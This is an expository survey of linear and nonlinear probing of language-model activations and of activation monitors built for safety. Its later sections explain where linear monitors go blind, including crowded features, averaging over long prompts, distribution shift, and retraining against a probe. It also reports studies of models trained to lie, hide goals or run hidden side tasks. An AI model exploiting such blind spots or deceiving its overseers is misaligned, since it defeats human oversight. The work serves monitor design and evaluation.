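The large MLP beats the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the memorising task, so its small advantage on the real task is weak evidence of nonlinear storage. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

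Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear and MLP probes on 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, using text in six languages. The probes predicted each word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. MLPs were slightly more accurate than linear probes on base forms in most layers, but they were less selective. Li and Subramani attribute part of the extra accuracy to memorisation.

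The control task works poorly for base forms, however, because a word's spelling almost determines its base form. A probe that memorises words therefore does well on both the real task and the control task, and selectivity was close to zero even for the linear probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks more broadly. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the linguistic task it is supposed to match.

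Control tasks also fail to detect a probe that computes its answer from other features. An MLP that combines "French" and "question" hasn't memorised anything, so it could be perfectly selective. A better comparison gives the same MLP only those other features. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) makes this comparison when probing CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for the spatial relation described in a caption. In an early layer, an MLP raised the probing score to as much as 0.214, where a score near zero means the probe found almost nothing. The same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption. The early layers still largely contain the individual words, so the MLP was probably working out the relation from them. By layer 10, the MLP's advantage had disappeared.

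A linear probe scored 0.359 on the word lists, well above the MLP's score, so a more flexible probe isn't always stronger.

### Readable features that the network may not use

Even when a linear probe succeeds, the network may not use the feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough untrained layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable. Three neurons are enough to show how this happens for two features.

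| z₁, z₂ | n₁ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂) | n₂ = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) | n₃ = ReLU(z₂ − z₁) | ½(n₁ − n₂ − n₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column, a linear readout of the neurons, equals the AND. It works because n₂ and n₃ each give the two features weights of opposite sign, so the features cancel when both are active. In a random layer, about half the neurons have opposite signs for any given pair of features. A linear probe for French questions could therefore succeed simply because "French" and "question" have passed through a nonlinear layer together.

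In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) make a similar argument about continuous quantities. They fed two numbers through fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. When the network had about 100 neurons and random weights, a linear probe already recovered both numbers almost perfectly, so training could hardly improve the probe's score.

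They then reversed the test, predicting the activations from the two numbers. At 1,024 neurons, the numbers explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with weight decay, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in the random network. Pretrained vision models scored higher than a random network would, but well below the ideal.

The reversed test is useful when a few quantities should dominate the activations, but it is too strict for superposition. In the running example, each of 4,096 equally strong features accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance, so each would score almost zero even though the network stores all of them linearly.

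Variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. In work from 2024 that they extended in 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute several features equally well, yet simple features explained more of the variance in the activations than complex ones. If language models have the same bias, crowding would affect complex features most, because strong features make weak ones harder to detect. Linear probes might then most often miss the properties that take the most computation.

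### Testing use with interventions

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the feature's presence in the activations to a full account of its role in the computation. A probe's accuracy supports claims at the lower levels. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature in the activations, run the later layers, and check whether the output changes as expected.

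The right vector for this edit is the feature direction aᵢ, which may differ from the probe vector bᵢ. In the earlier example, "cat" has direction (1, 0), "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8), and the exact probe for "cat" is (1, −0.75). Adding the probe vector to the activations raises the cat value by about 1.56 and lowers the happy value by about 0.94. Because the edit changes both features, if the model then writes a gloomier text about cats, the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible.

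Because an MLP probe doesn't supply a single vector to add, researchers adjust the activations in small steps until the probe's answer changes. Such an edit may change the answer through a quirk of the probe without affecting anything the network uses, so only the network's own output counts as evidence that it uses the feature. Li and Subramani's steering experiments don't show that the model uses inflection information, because they didn't measure whether the model wrote a different form of the word. They added the difference between two inflections' average activations, such as past tense and "-ing" forms, and checked whether their linear probe changed its answer. It usually did, which confirms that the difference points in a direction the probe responds to.

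A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the feature elsewhere, or the edit may have been too small to cross a threshold in a later layer. An edit of the same length in an unrelated direction is a useful comparison, because any sufficiently large change will disturb the output.

Sometimes an intervention works even though a decoder fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. Two simple decoders, the model's own output layer and a version of it with adjusted scales, could not recover the answer in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task. An MLP recovered it in five of these. Neither simple decoder was a linear probe trained for the task. Such a probe might also have succeeded in those five cases, so they aren't evidence of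 nonlinear encoding.

### The Othello board

The best-known disagreement between linear and nonlinear probes comes from a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in Othello. Its input was a list of earlier moves, with no picture of the board. MLP probes could recover the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations, while linear probes did badly. When the researchers edited the activations until the MLP decoded a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This showed that the network used a representation of the board, which seemed to be nonlinear.

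In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for black and white had reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

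A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let s be +1 for a stone that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's stone. Let t be +1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The stone's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = s · t.

Suppose the network stores s along a direction. Since s equals c on black's turns and is its opposite on white's, a linear probe trained on both players' turns can't use s to predict c, because the two agree only half the time. An Othello game starts with four stones and lasts about 60 moves, so about 54% of squares are occupied on average. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every stone would be right about 73% of the time. This is near the top of the accuracy range for the black and white probes, so they may have learned almost nothing about colour.

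An MLP can recover the colour by multiplying s by t. It is equally accurate to say that the original probes looked for the wrong feature or that the MLP computed the colour from s and t. Training separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns would have revealed this relationship, since s alone determines the colour once t is fixed.

This also explains why the original intervention worked. If the turn doesn't change, changing a stone from black to white is the same edit as changing it from "mine" to "yours". Li and colleagues' nonlinear edits therefore changed the feature that the network used, before anyone had identified it. Nanda and colleagues later got a similar effect by adding a single vector.

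In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested a target of this type in isolation. They placed two values of ±1 along random directions in 64 dimensions and trained probes to detect whether the values were equal. A linear probe was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. A quadratic probe, which can also use products of pairs of activations, was right every time.

Lee and Kondor recommend polynomial probes because two networks can compute the same outputs from different coordinates. If the final layers of two networks give identical scores for every input, then under mild conditions one layer's activations are a linear transformation of the other's, possibly with a constant shift. A family of probes should be equally powerful in both coordinate systems. Lee and Kondor prove that, among families with a fixed number of adjustable weights that combine linearly, only polynomials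 up to a given degree meet this requirement. Linear probes are the family of degree one, so a quadratic probe is the natural next test when a linear one fails. The linear relationship between activations holds exactly for the final layer, and Lee and Kondor leave open what should replace it in earlier layers.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

Redefining the feature doesn't always make a linear probe work. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to repeat the sequence afterwards. The smallest networks used the same directions for tokens at every position and encoded each token's position in the size of its contribution.

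A simplified version has two tokens, A along (1, 0) and B along (0, 1). The first token has full strength and the second has half strength.

| Sequence | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| B, B | (0, 1½) |
| B, A | (½, 1) |
| A, B | (1, ½) |
| A, A | (1½, 0) |

The four vectors lie on a straight line. Along that line, the first token is B, B, A, A, so one cut-off separates A from B. The second token is B, A, B, A, which no single cut-off can separate, so a linear probe for it is wrong on at least one of the four sequences.

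A decoder that works in steps, as matching pursuit does, can recover both tokens. It identifies the first token from the larger coordinate, subtracts 1 from that coordinate, and identifies the second token from whichever coordinate is then larger.

Whether this code is nonlinear depends on the definition. The activation vector is a sum in which "the first token is A" contributes (1, 0) and "the second token is A" contributes (½, 0), so a given change to the second token always shifts the activations by the same vector. But the two contributions are parallel, so any linear probe that responds to A in second place responds twice as strongly to A in first place. Csordás and colleagues call the representation nonlinear because the positions do not occupy separate subspaces.

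The researchers also checked that the networks used this storage by magnitude. They learned the scale for each position, replaced a chosen token's contribution with another's, and found that the networks repeated the altered sequence. Larger networks stored the positions linearly. Storage by magnitude may therefore be a solution for networks with very few dimensions, although a language model could also have too few dimensions for some of its features.

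### Days on a circle

Language models seem to represent the days of the week as points on a circle. In a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and colleagues found circular arrangements of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and showed that these models used the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one. A matched filter for Monday returns 1 on Monday, 0.62 on the neighbouring days and negative values on the rest. A cut-off at 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly, and the same method works for each of the other days. A linear probe can also detect the weekend, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. It can't detect the group "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" without mistakes, because no straight line separates these three points from the other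 four. A linear regression that predicts the day number, from 0 to 6, explains only 66% of the variance.

A linear probe can therefore read some properties of the day from the same circle but not others. Changing Monday to Tuesday shifts the activations in a different direction from changing Thursday to Friday, so no single direction represents the day number. The horizontal and vertical positions on the circle each have their own direction, and an MLP can calculate the day number from them.

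The circle could also be seven ordinary features crowded into a plane. Their directions would overlap heavily, but a text usually mentions one day at a time, so the overlap would cause little interference. Seven points alone aren't enough to tell which description is right. Intermediate times could help, since a continuous variable would place late Monday evening slightly closer to Tuesday, which there is no reason to expect from seven on/off features.

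Lee and colleagues list several more arrangements that researchers have found, including spirals for numbers. They also cite evidence that the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B represent a relation linearly when the two things it connects often appear together in text, such as a country and its capital, but not when they rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive. They argue that anyone making a claim about linear representation needs to specify the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. In the Othello case, changing only the feature definition reversed the conclusion.

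### Comparisons on language models

Several recent studies trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of probe that classified prompts as harmful or harmless in four language models: a linear probe, a bilinear probe, two kinds of MLP, and a polynomial probe with products of up to five activations. The table gives F1 scores, using the nonlinear probe that did best on each model's test set. The validation examples came from the same collection as the training examples.

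| Model | Linear probe, test | Best nonlinear probe, test | Gain on test | Same probe's gain on validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 (polynomial) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 (polynomial) | 0.04 | 1.85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 (polynomial) | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 (bilinear) | 1.54 | 1.60 |

The gains are small even though the table shows the best performer for each model, chosen after the fact. On Qwen3, almost all of the gain disappeared between validation and test, which suggests that the polynomial had fitted patterns specific to the training data. Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 10% for particular categories of prompt, which averages can hide.

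Other tasks give similar results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports on probes for the truthfulness of medical statements. Across four models, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the average AUC from 0.741 to 0.763. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style showed a clear difference between the two probes. In *MedProb* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, an MLP raised accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% on one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% on another.

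Lee and Kondor found a much larger gain. They tested whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained 30 linear probes for each of the two words, then combined the 60 readings in different ways.

| Model | Linear combination, AUC | Low-rank quadratic combination, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.930 |
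| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.955 |

If singular is +1 and plural is −1, a subject and verb agree when the product of their values is +1, so agreement is a quadratic function of the two values. Each subject and verb came from different sentences, so the model never processed them together and can't have stored whether they agree. The quadratic probe must have computed agreement from two features that were already linearly readable. The experiment shows that quadratic probes are good at combining features, but it isn't evidence of anything hidden from linear probes.

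The combination worked best when it was restricted to low rank. A full quadratic combination of the 60 readings overfitted and reached an AUC of only 0.82 to 0.87. Probes on the raw activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than the low-rank combination.

None of these studies shows the crowding that the theory predicts, because none measured how many overlapping features were active or checked whether the linear probe's errors increased with that number. The small gains could come from crowding, but a slightly curved boundary between the classes or computation by the probe would explain them just as well.

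The small gains aren't good evidence against crowding either, because small MLPs are badly suited to removing it. In the running example, even a hidden layer of 2,048 neurons would hardly improve the reading of a weak feature. Li and Subramani's MLPs had 64 hidden units, and those in the truthfulness study had 128. If only a few dozen features cause most of the interference, a small MLP could remove it, but so could a linear probe.

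A much larger MLP, with enough hidden units to estimate thousands of features, could also memorise words and compute complicated answers, as the control tasks showed for 1,000 units. Sparse coding is a better test of crowding because it estimates the features from unlabelled activations, so it can't fit the label. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 70M, it was the only unsupervised method that beat a probe on the raw activations, but that alone doesn't establish crowding. A more direct test would sort the texts by how many overlapping features are active. If crowding is the cause, sparse coding's advantage should be largest in the texts where many are active.

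## What a linear activation monitor can miss

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use a language model. It computes a score from activations the model already produces and raises an alarm when the score passes a cut-off. The alarm may block an answer, notify a person or send the text to a slower check. AI companies use these monitors to look for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks, and researchers are testing them on models that lie or carry out hidden tasks.

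Linear probes are popular as monitors because they need very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model with a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and the classifier about 8 billion.

Probing studies mostly report accuracy, F1 or AUC, but these scores understate how hard a monitor's task is. Nearly all the texts a monitor scores are harmless, so its cut-off must be high enough to keep false alarms rare, and a high cut-off misses more of the harmful texts.

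### From interference to missed cases

In the running example, 4,096 features share 512 dimensions, and the interference on a matched-filter reading is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of √(k/d). Suppose the monitor may raise a false alarm on one harmless input in 1,000. A Gaussian variable exceeds 3.09 standard deviations that often, so with 40 active features the cut-off has to be 3.09 × 0.28, or about 0.86. Readings of a full-strength feature are centred on 1, only half a standard deviation above the cut-off, and about 31% of them fall below it. In general,

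share of cases caught = Φ(z/√(k/d) − q),

where z is the feature's strength and q is the cut-off in standard deviations.

| False-alarm rate | q | Full strength, k = 40 | Full strength, k = 80 | A tenth of full strength, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 89% | 58% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 69% | 29% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 44% | 12% | 0.04% |

Without noise, an iterative decoder with the correct dictionary recovers the feature exactly in all three cases. A linear monitor can have a high AUC and still miss the feature most of the time. For the full-strength feature at k = 80, the AUC is 0.96, but a monitor limited to 0.1% false alarms misses 71% of the feature's occurrences. The AUC also understates the value of small improvements. Training the probe raises the signal-to-interference ratio by 7%, which increases the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.97 but increases the share of occurrences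 caught from 29% to 35%.

Real probe scores can give lower detection rates than Gaussian scores with the same AUC. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports on a linear probe for false statements by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts of Gemini agents, and it had an AUC of 0.979. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a probe with that AUC would catch about 79% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 71% at 1%. This probe caught 56.8% and 18.9%. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers set the cut-off on single neutral turns but scored whole transcripts as caught or missed. A few harmless turns with very high scores would also widen the gap.

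When a feature is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the feature, so a million inputs include 100 real cases. At k = 40 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 69 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms are real. Lowering the rate to 0.001% cuts the false alarms to ten, but the monitor then catches only 25 of the 100 cases.

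### Averaging over tokens

A monitor can average its scores over the tokens in a text. If the feature is active on every token and the interference is independent across tokens, averaging over n tokens divides the standard deviation of the interference by √n. For the weak feature in the table, averaging over 100 tokens would raise the share caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 69%.

But the errors are probably far from independent. A French legal contract stays French and legal from beginning to end, so those two features push the reading in the same direction on every token. If the errors on any two tokens have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

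(k/d) · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below ρ times the original variance. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging over 100 tokens catches only about 1% of the weak cases, and a million tokens would hardly do better.

Averaging scores over the whole text also works poorly when the feature appears only briefly. Suppose a full-strength feature is active on 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000, with 40 features active on each token and independent errors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per text, averaging over the whole text catches 2.5% of such cases. Taking the highest single score catches about 72%, even though the cut-off has to rise to 4.75 standard deviations to allow for 1,000 chances of a false alarm. Averaging within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest window average catches nearly all of them.

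Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built monitors for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The long test prompts combined a request with whole software repositories, and the harmless prompts among them averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Attention probes, which appear in several rows below, learn how much weight to give each token.

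| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
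| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed attacks mainly because it averaged over the whole prompt, not because it was linear. The same kind of probe found nearly all the attacks when it didn't average this way. A learned weighted average didn't solve the problem on its own, because the small weights on harmless tokens add up when there are enough of them. Using only the highest-scoring token can cause false alarms instead, since a longer prompt is more likely to contain an odd token that scores high. Training on long prompts worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini.

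*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) found a milder version of the problem. Its averaged linear probe did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6% as much to run as the main model. With a moving average, the probe performed between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much to run as the main model.

The cut-off also has to be set from the same kind of score that the monitor uses. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that a linear probe caught 96% of deceptive answers in a role-playing test with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judged each answer by its average token score. With a cut-off based on whole answers,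 the probe caught 73.2%. This drop is a little surprising, because averages usually vary less than single-token scores and would allow a lower cut-off. Perhaps some short harmless answers had high averages but contributed few tokens to the pool used to set the original cut-off.

### Conditions for a blind spot

Interference and noise together determine when a monitor on a single token misses most cases. Let s² be the average squared strength of the other active features, and σ the standard deviation that noise adds to a reading. The monitor misses more than half of the cases when the feature's expected reading is below the cut-off:

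z < q · √(ks²/d + σ²).

A feature can meet this condition because many others are active or because it is weak. In the running example without noise, a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate misses more than half of the full-strength cases once about 54 features are active. L1 minimisation recovers every feature up to about 104 active features. The range between these two numbers is a blind spot in the strict sense, because an efficient decoder could read a feature that the monitor usually misses. The size of this range depends heavily on the acceptable false alarm rate. At 1%, the monitor's limit rises to about 95 and the blind spot almost disappears.

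The blind spot covers nearly the whole range for a feature at a tenth of full strength, because even one other feature at full strength raises the 0.1% cut-off to about 0.14, above the weak feature's expected reading of 0.1.

Noise affects which missed cases a better decoder could catch. If noise makes up 3% of the squared length of the activations at k = 40 (σ = 0.05), AMP would catch only about 4% of the weak cases at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Even an ideal decoder given every other feature's value would catch only 14%. With the same σ and 80 active features, AMP would catch practically every full-strength case, while the linear monitor catches 28%. Better decoding is therefore most promising for strong features when many features are active. For weak features, it also requires activations with very little noise.

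Gaps in the training data can cause a linear monitor to miss a feature even when there is no crowding. In the three-feature example of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, a probe that made no mistakes on familiar pairs missed three quarters of the cases in a new pair. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme case in language models. Truth probes trained only on contexts where the model complied with its task had an AUC near zero in deceptive contexts, which means they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. Probes trained on both kinds of context had an AUC of 1.

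A likely reason is that two features have identical labels in the first kind of training data. When a model always answers truthfully, "this answer is true" and "the model will give this answer" are true of the same examples, so a probe can learn either one. In deceptive contexts, the two features have opposite values. The successful probes were also linear, so better training data fixed the problem here without a more powerful decoder.

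Further training of the model can also make a good probe unreliable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUC of probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that didn't use the probes. Training a model against a probe can have the same effect. A monitor therefore needs to be retested whenever the model changes.

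### Whether the model can use what the monitor misses

A feature that a linear monitor misses matters for safety mainly if the model can use it. A single neuron reads features no better than a linear probe does, so the model would have to combine many neurons or several layers to use a feature that no linear probe can read. Nobody has yet shown that language models do this.

A model might still be influenced by a reading of a feature that is too unreliable to justify an alarm. Slight pushes towards a harmful choice on each of several thousand tokens could add up. A model could also strengthen the feature over several layers before acting on it, in which case a probe on a later layer would be more likely to detect it.

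A language model scores the possible next words with a linear readout of its final activations, so whatever decides the next word is linearly readable in those activations as a preference for that word. But the preference alone doesn't show why the model has it. For example, an honest model and a lying one may both prefer "No" when asked whether they have a hidden goal.

### Detecting lies

Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes can tell such answers apart. They first prompted 31 open models to lie about facts they knew. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They compared Apollo's probe, a new probe that reads the activations just as the model answers "did you lie?", and a language model that judged the written reasoning.

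On prompted lies, the two probes had median balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. On the trained lies, Apollo's probe fell to 0.52 and the new probe to 0.65. The judge reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used the written reasoning to verify that the models held their hidden beliefs.

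Apollo's probe found some usable signal in the activations, but far too little for a strict cut-off. Its AUC was 0.75, although its balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. If the scores were Gaussian, a probe with that AUC and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make models hide the user's gender, Apollo's probe still did badly, so it probably didn't generalise to this kind of lie. The new probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the models' extra training caused its decline. The probe search included two-layer MLPs, so adding a nonlinearity at a single layer didn't prevent these failures.

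Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much better results with more data and probes that read more of the activations. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain a statement that contradicts something earlier in the same text. They compared four designs:

- a set of linear probes, one per layer, each reading one token;
- a matching set of MLPs with 256 hidden units;
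- a covariance probe, which reads several layers at once and measures how their activations vary together over many tokens;
- an axial probe, a small transformer that attends over both tokens and layers.

One test used transcripts of agents, some of which were told to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". At a 1% false alarm rate, the covariance probe caught more of the largest Qwen model's hidden-task steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3, by 25 to 28 percentage points. The monitor read the transcript without the agent's reasoning. In one of the two test environments, the best probe's AUC was only one point higher than the best text monitor's, at 98.7% versus 97.7%.

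These catch rates are somewhat optimistic, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set each cut-off on the same harmless steps they used for the test. They note that false alarms may still be a problem in real deployments. In the longer transcripts, a general question caused too many false alarms, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

They also tested identical denials that were lies from one model and honest from another, using seven models trained by Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The axial probe's AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. The probe did far better than the earlier ones, but this doesn't show that it found information that was otherwise inaccessible, because the models' own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" reached a median AUC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

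A monitor can also miss a hidden goal because the goal isn't active. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and to behave normally with everyone else. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms. When free users asked the same question, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The model may not represent itself as having the goal in that context, in which case no decoder could find the goal there.

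### Screening in two stages

A monitor can use a lower cut-off if its alarms only trigger a second check. In Anthropic's current design, a linear probe scores every conversation, and a high score sends the text to a separate language model. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the language model at 0.45. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a shadow deployment alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports roughly 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4.

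In the running example, lowering the cut-off so that the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless inputs instead of 0.1% raises the share of full-strength cases it catches from 69% to 98% at k = 40 and from 29% to 82% at k = 80. When the feature is at a tenth of full strength, the probe still catches only 11% of cases. The second stage never receives the cases the probe misses, so the two-stage system misses them too.

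Kramár and colleagues also used their probe alone to clear some inputs and block others, and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower estimated error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their measure of error weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

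Combining a probe with a text classifier helps most when they make different mistakes. If two readings have the same signal-to-interference ratio and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the ratio by √(2/(1 + ρ)). At k = 80 and 0.1% false alarms, one reading would catch 29% of cases and two independent readings would catch 69%, but two readings with a correlation of 0.8 would catch only 34%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers. The probe combined with a small classifier also let fewer attacks through than a pair of classifiers that used more compute.

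### Richer probes and their costs

A monitor can get several readings of the same feature with little extra computation by reading several layers. The readings aren't independent, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, which carries much of the interference forward. Even so, the linear probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set when it read all layers, and it consistently did worse with fewer. Some of the gain from reading more layers may come from features that are easy to read in only part of the network.

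Nonlinear probes have a less consistent record. In the hidden-task test of Hollinsworth and colleagues, linear, MLP, covariance and axial probes had AUCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was the exception, with AUCs of 0.89 for the linear probes, 0.94 for the MLPs and 0.98 for the covariance and axial probes. The linear probes and the MLPs read the same tokens and layers, so the 0.05 difference comes from the nonlinearity. The covariance and axial probes' further gain of 0.04 could come from reading more tokens or from using a more flexible function. On politically sensitive questions that models from China often answer falsely, all four designs had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

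*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (2025), by Alex McKenzie and colleagues, also found that attention probes were among the best when the test texts differed from the training data. However, attention probes failed on Google's very long prompts, so their benefit depends on how closely the training texts match the monitored texts in length.

Nonlinear probes seldom need too much computation to be practical as monitors. The polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues adds 64 learned directions for each degree above the first, so at degree five it has about 257 times as many weights as a linear probe, but it is still tiny next to a language model. It can also stop early, computing the higher degrees only for inputs that the lower ones leave uncertain. In their tests, stopping early often gave the accuracy of the full polynomial with little more computation, on average,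 than the linear probe.

Labels are scarcer, and crowding makes each one less informative. A researcher can estimate a feature's direction by taking the average activations of n examples with the feature and subtracting the average activations of n examples without it. Other active features leave an error in this estimate with a squared length of about 2k/n, which lowers the signal-to-interference ratio by a factor of √(1 + 2k/n). The table gives the share of full-strength cases the monitor catches at k = 80 with a 0.1% false alarm rate.

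| Labelled examples of each kind | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| Unlimited | 29% |

A feature at a tenth of full strength needs 100 times as many labels for the same relative accuracy. Richer probes have more weights to fit, and Oldfield and colleagues expect theirs to need stronger safeguards against overfitting when labels are few. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes were still improving on the hidden-task test at 153,000 training examples.

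Testing a monitor takes many labels too. If it raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless texts, a researcher can be only 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Verifying a rate that low also requires labels that are wrong less often than the monitor raises false alarms. The labels in McKenzie and colleagues' study, which a language model assigned, were not reliable enough for this. Human reviewers agreed with 86.7% of them, and with each other 77.6% of the time.

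Sparse decoding separates the features without labels, but it takes a lot of computation. With the dictionary of 65,536 directions for Llama 3.1 8B, each round of iterative thresholding takes about 270 million multiplications per token, mostly to compare the part of the activation not yet explained with every direction. The model itself uses about 8 billion per token, so 30 rounds take about as much computation as running the model. A sparse autoencoder needs only one pass. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers built on these autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data, although autoencoders trained for a single field, such as medicine, were more stable.

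A company could limit computation by decoding only the inputs that a linear probe escalates, but it would never examine the cases the probe missed. It could estimate how many such cases there are by also decoding a small random sample of all traffic. For a rare feature, the sample would have to be large. If one input in 10,000 contains the feature, 100,000 decoded inputs would include only about ten examples, and the decoder would find them only if the dictionary had an accurate direction for that feature.
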